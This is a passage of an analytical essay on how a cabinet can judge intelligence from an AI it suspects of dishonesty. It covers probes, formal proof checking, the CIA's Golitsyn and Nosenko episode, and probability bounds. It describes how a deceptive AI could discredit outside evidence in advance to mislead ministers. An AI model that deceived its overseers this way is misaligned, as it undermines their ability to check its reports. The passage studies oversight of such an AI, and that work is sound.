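Researchers check that a probe works by testing it on questions whose answers they know. The cabinet could build and test one on questions about bridges, but it would have to assume that the probe still worked on questions about the rival's intentions. This remaining gap is the problem the Alignment Research Center started from. Even a perfect probe would show only what the AI believes, which may be wrong. But it would resolve the doubt about the AI's sincerity, and ministers could then treat the AI as an ordinary fallible analyst. People, or at least some other system, would have to build and read the probe.

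### Why a proof is easier to trust than an estimate

In mathematics, people can already accept results from an AI they don't trust. If the AI writes a proof in a formal language, a separate program can check each step against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a sound checker would reject every false proof from a dishonest AI, however many it wrote.

Even then, people have to do part of the checking. Wheeler used an automated theorem prover for his proofs, and his dissertation treats separately whether the conclusions follow from the assumptions and whether the assumptions describe the real world. Software can settle the first question, but for the second a person has to read the statement and decide whether it means what everyone thinks it means.

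A checker has almost nothing with which to verify a claim such as "the rival intends to attack in June." The evidence is incomplete, and no rules determine how much an ambiguous order should count. If the rival's president has not decided, there may not yet be a fact to check. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes Michael Hayden, who directed both the CIA and the National Security Agency: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence."

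Analysts can check parts of an estimate much as they would check a proof, because some evidence is hard to find but easy to confirm. The AI may need a million comparisons to find the one picture that shows a new fuel depot, but an analyst can confirm in a minute that the picture shows it. If the AI's key to a code turns a page of nonsense into readable military orders, the readable text is strong evidence that the key is right. The cabinet can ask the AI to attach such evidence to each step of its argument and give little weight to steps without it.

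Confirming individual pieces of evidence reduces how much the cabinet has to take on trust, but it doesn't check how the AI weighed them, and it can't establish that nothing important is missing.

### Golitsyn and Nosenko

These checks work only if the cabinet listens when outside evidence contradicts what it has come to believe. The CIA's experience in the 1960s shows how too much suspicion can leave the cabinet unable to do that.

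Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Helsinki in December 1961. Royden (2011), in *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"*, recounts that Golitsyn brought 23 KGB documents and one substantive lead, to a Soviet agent called "Sasha" who had worked for the CIA in Germany. He also brought a theory that the KGB was deceiving the West on an enormous scale, with help from agents high in the CIA.

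James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, already had reasons to believe something similar. During the Second World War he had seen British intelligence control virtually every German agent in Britain. Soviet intelligence had run sham resistance movements for years, and Kim Philby, a British officer he had long lunches with in Washington, turned out to be a Soviet spy. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, Robarge (2009) judges that Angleton was justified in presuming that the KGB had penetrated the CIA too.

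Angleton then let Golitsyn judge the other sources. Golitsyn read the files on defectors and volunteers from the Soviet bloc and judged them all unreliable. One was Michal Goleniewski, a Polish officer whose information had exposed several Soviet spies in Britain and West Germany. Another was Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who had supplied secrets of great value during the Cuban missile crisis and whom Moscow had executed in May 1963. Angleton at first seemed to accept Penkovskiy as genuine, but he changed his mind after Golitsyn read the case files that same year.

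Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected about two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said that the KGB had nothing to do with the murder. Some of his information also conflicted with Golitsyn's. Those who believed Golitsyn concluded that the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit him, and the CIA held Nosenko in solitary confinement and interrogated him as an enemy.

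Evidence could no longer help him, because his opponents could fit any result to their theory that the KGB was using him to deceive. His supporters pointed to the spies the FBI had identified from his leads, and argued that the KGB would never have given up so much. To his opponents, giving up more meant only that the KGB was planning a larger deception. If he had brought less, they would have called him worthless, as some of them did.

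The agency eventually accepted Nosenko, but Tennent Bagley, the CIA officer who first handled him, later published a detailed case that Moscow had sent Nosenko to hide its agents inside American intelligence. Robarge notes critics' complaint that Bagley relied on unnamed former KGB officers for essential points. Golitsyn was right that "Sasha" existed, but he was badly wrong about much else, and Sasha did much less damage than Angleton had feared.

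The harm done by the suspicion is also disputed. Royden reports that veterans thought it had paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Robarge lists the claim that Angleton effectively shut those operations down among several that are not completely true or cannot be shown. But he still concludes that Angleton did more harm than good, partly because Angleton had no source except Golitsyn, human or technical, to guide his search for traitors. One former member of Angleton's staff eventually applied Angleton's own reasoning to him and decided that he was either a fraud or a KGB agent.

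A suspect AI could weaken outside evidence by discrediting it in advance. Suppose the AI warns that the rival has taken control of the embassy's contacts and will use them to send reassurance, and the attaché's cable then reports that all is calm. If ministers think the warning has an even chance of being right, and that controlled contacts would report calm whatever the truth, the probability of danger falls to 0.42 instead of 0.22. The probability that the AI is honest stays at 0.41 instead of falling to 0.30. If ministers are certain that the warning is right, the cable changes neither probability.

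The warning might be true, since rivals do plant false sources. But the suspect AI's claims about the embassy also need independent support. Officials can protect the check by judging how reliable the attaché's contacts are before they know what she has reported, and by using evidence that the AI did not supply.

Officials who distrust the AI can also reason in a circle. If they take its mistakes as signs of disloyalty and its successes as attempts to win their trust, they are reasoning about it as Angleton and his associates reasoned about Nosenko. A rival could easily exploit this by planting false signs that it had corrupted a good AI, leading the state to switch the AI off. To avoid this, the officials have to be able to name, in advance, a result that would make them trust the AI more.

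Angleton's excesses also made later officers less willing to look for real deception. Bruce describes the CIA's operations officers in the early 1980s as fiercely unsympathetic to claims that the Soviets were deceiving them on a large scale. In the same decade, the KGB began replacing the agents Aldrich Ames had betrayed with sources it controlled.

### When no check exists

Sometimes the faction cannot get evidence from outside the AI in time. For example, the embassy may have closed, the linguists may have retired, and the cabinet may have only until morning to respond to the alarm. Wood points out that soldiers often have little chance to look for outside information before acting on what an AI tells them.

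The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, whom Goldman discusses, hold that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it. But Burge's principle, like Alston's account of perception, makes an exception when there are stronger reasons for doubt, and the cabinet already has such reasons.

A party that distrusts its AI can still rely on what it knew about the rival before it began using the AI. It also knows that the AI raised an alarm, and whether the alarm contradicts last week's report. Even if it has no idea how a dishonest AI behaves, it can work out how far the alarm could mislead it.

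This calculation uses the earlier example's figures for an honest AI and its 0.3 starting probability of danger. Dishonest AIs could range from the most misleading, which would raise the alarm only when the rival was harmless, to the least misleading, which would raise it only when the rival was dangerous. These two extremes set the limits, and every other dishonest AI leads to a figure between them.

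| Initial probability that the AI is honest | Lowest possible danger after an alarm | Highest possible danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Ignoring the AI's alarm is as much a judgment about the AI as believing it. A minister who ignores the alarm leaves her estimate of the danger at 0.30. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is honest, she contradicts herself, because any estimate consistent with the alarm would then be above 0.30. On these figures, an alarm must raise the estimate of anyone who is more than 56% sure that the AI is honest. Below that level, 0.30 is possible, but only if a dishonest AI would behave in one particular way, and the minister has no evidence about how it would behave.

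Ignoring the AI is also hard. A cabinet that discards the threat estimate but still reads the 200 pictures is relying on the AI's selection. To ignore the AI completely, the cabinet would have to use only what its own people can read in a night, and assume that this small sample is a better guide than the large, possibly slanted one. The small sample may be better, but that also depends on how slanted the AI is.

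The table does not show where the initial trust should come from, but it cannot come from the AI. The cabinet may have general grounds for trust, such as how often people have caught similar systems misbehaving, or what it knows about how this one was trained. If the cabinet has no grounds at all, no row of the table applies, and the alarm is compatible with any level of danger.

With even moderate grounds, a cabinet can be fairly sure after an alarm that something is wrong, though it cannot tell from the alarm alone whether the problem is the rival or its own AI. If it started from a probability of 0.3 that the rival was dangerous and 0.7 that the AI was honest, the chance of a dangerous rival, a dishonest AI or both was 51% before the alarm. After the alarm, that chance is 91% in the original example, where a dishonest AI nearly always raises the alarm. It is at least 79% however a dishonest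 AI behaves, because an honest AI seldom raises the alarm about a harmless rival.
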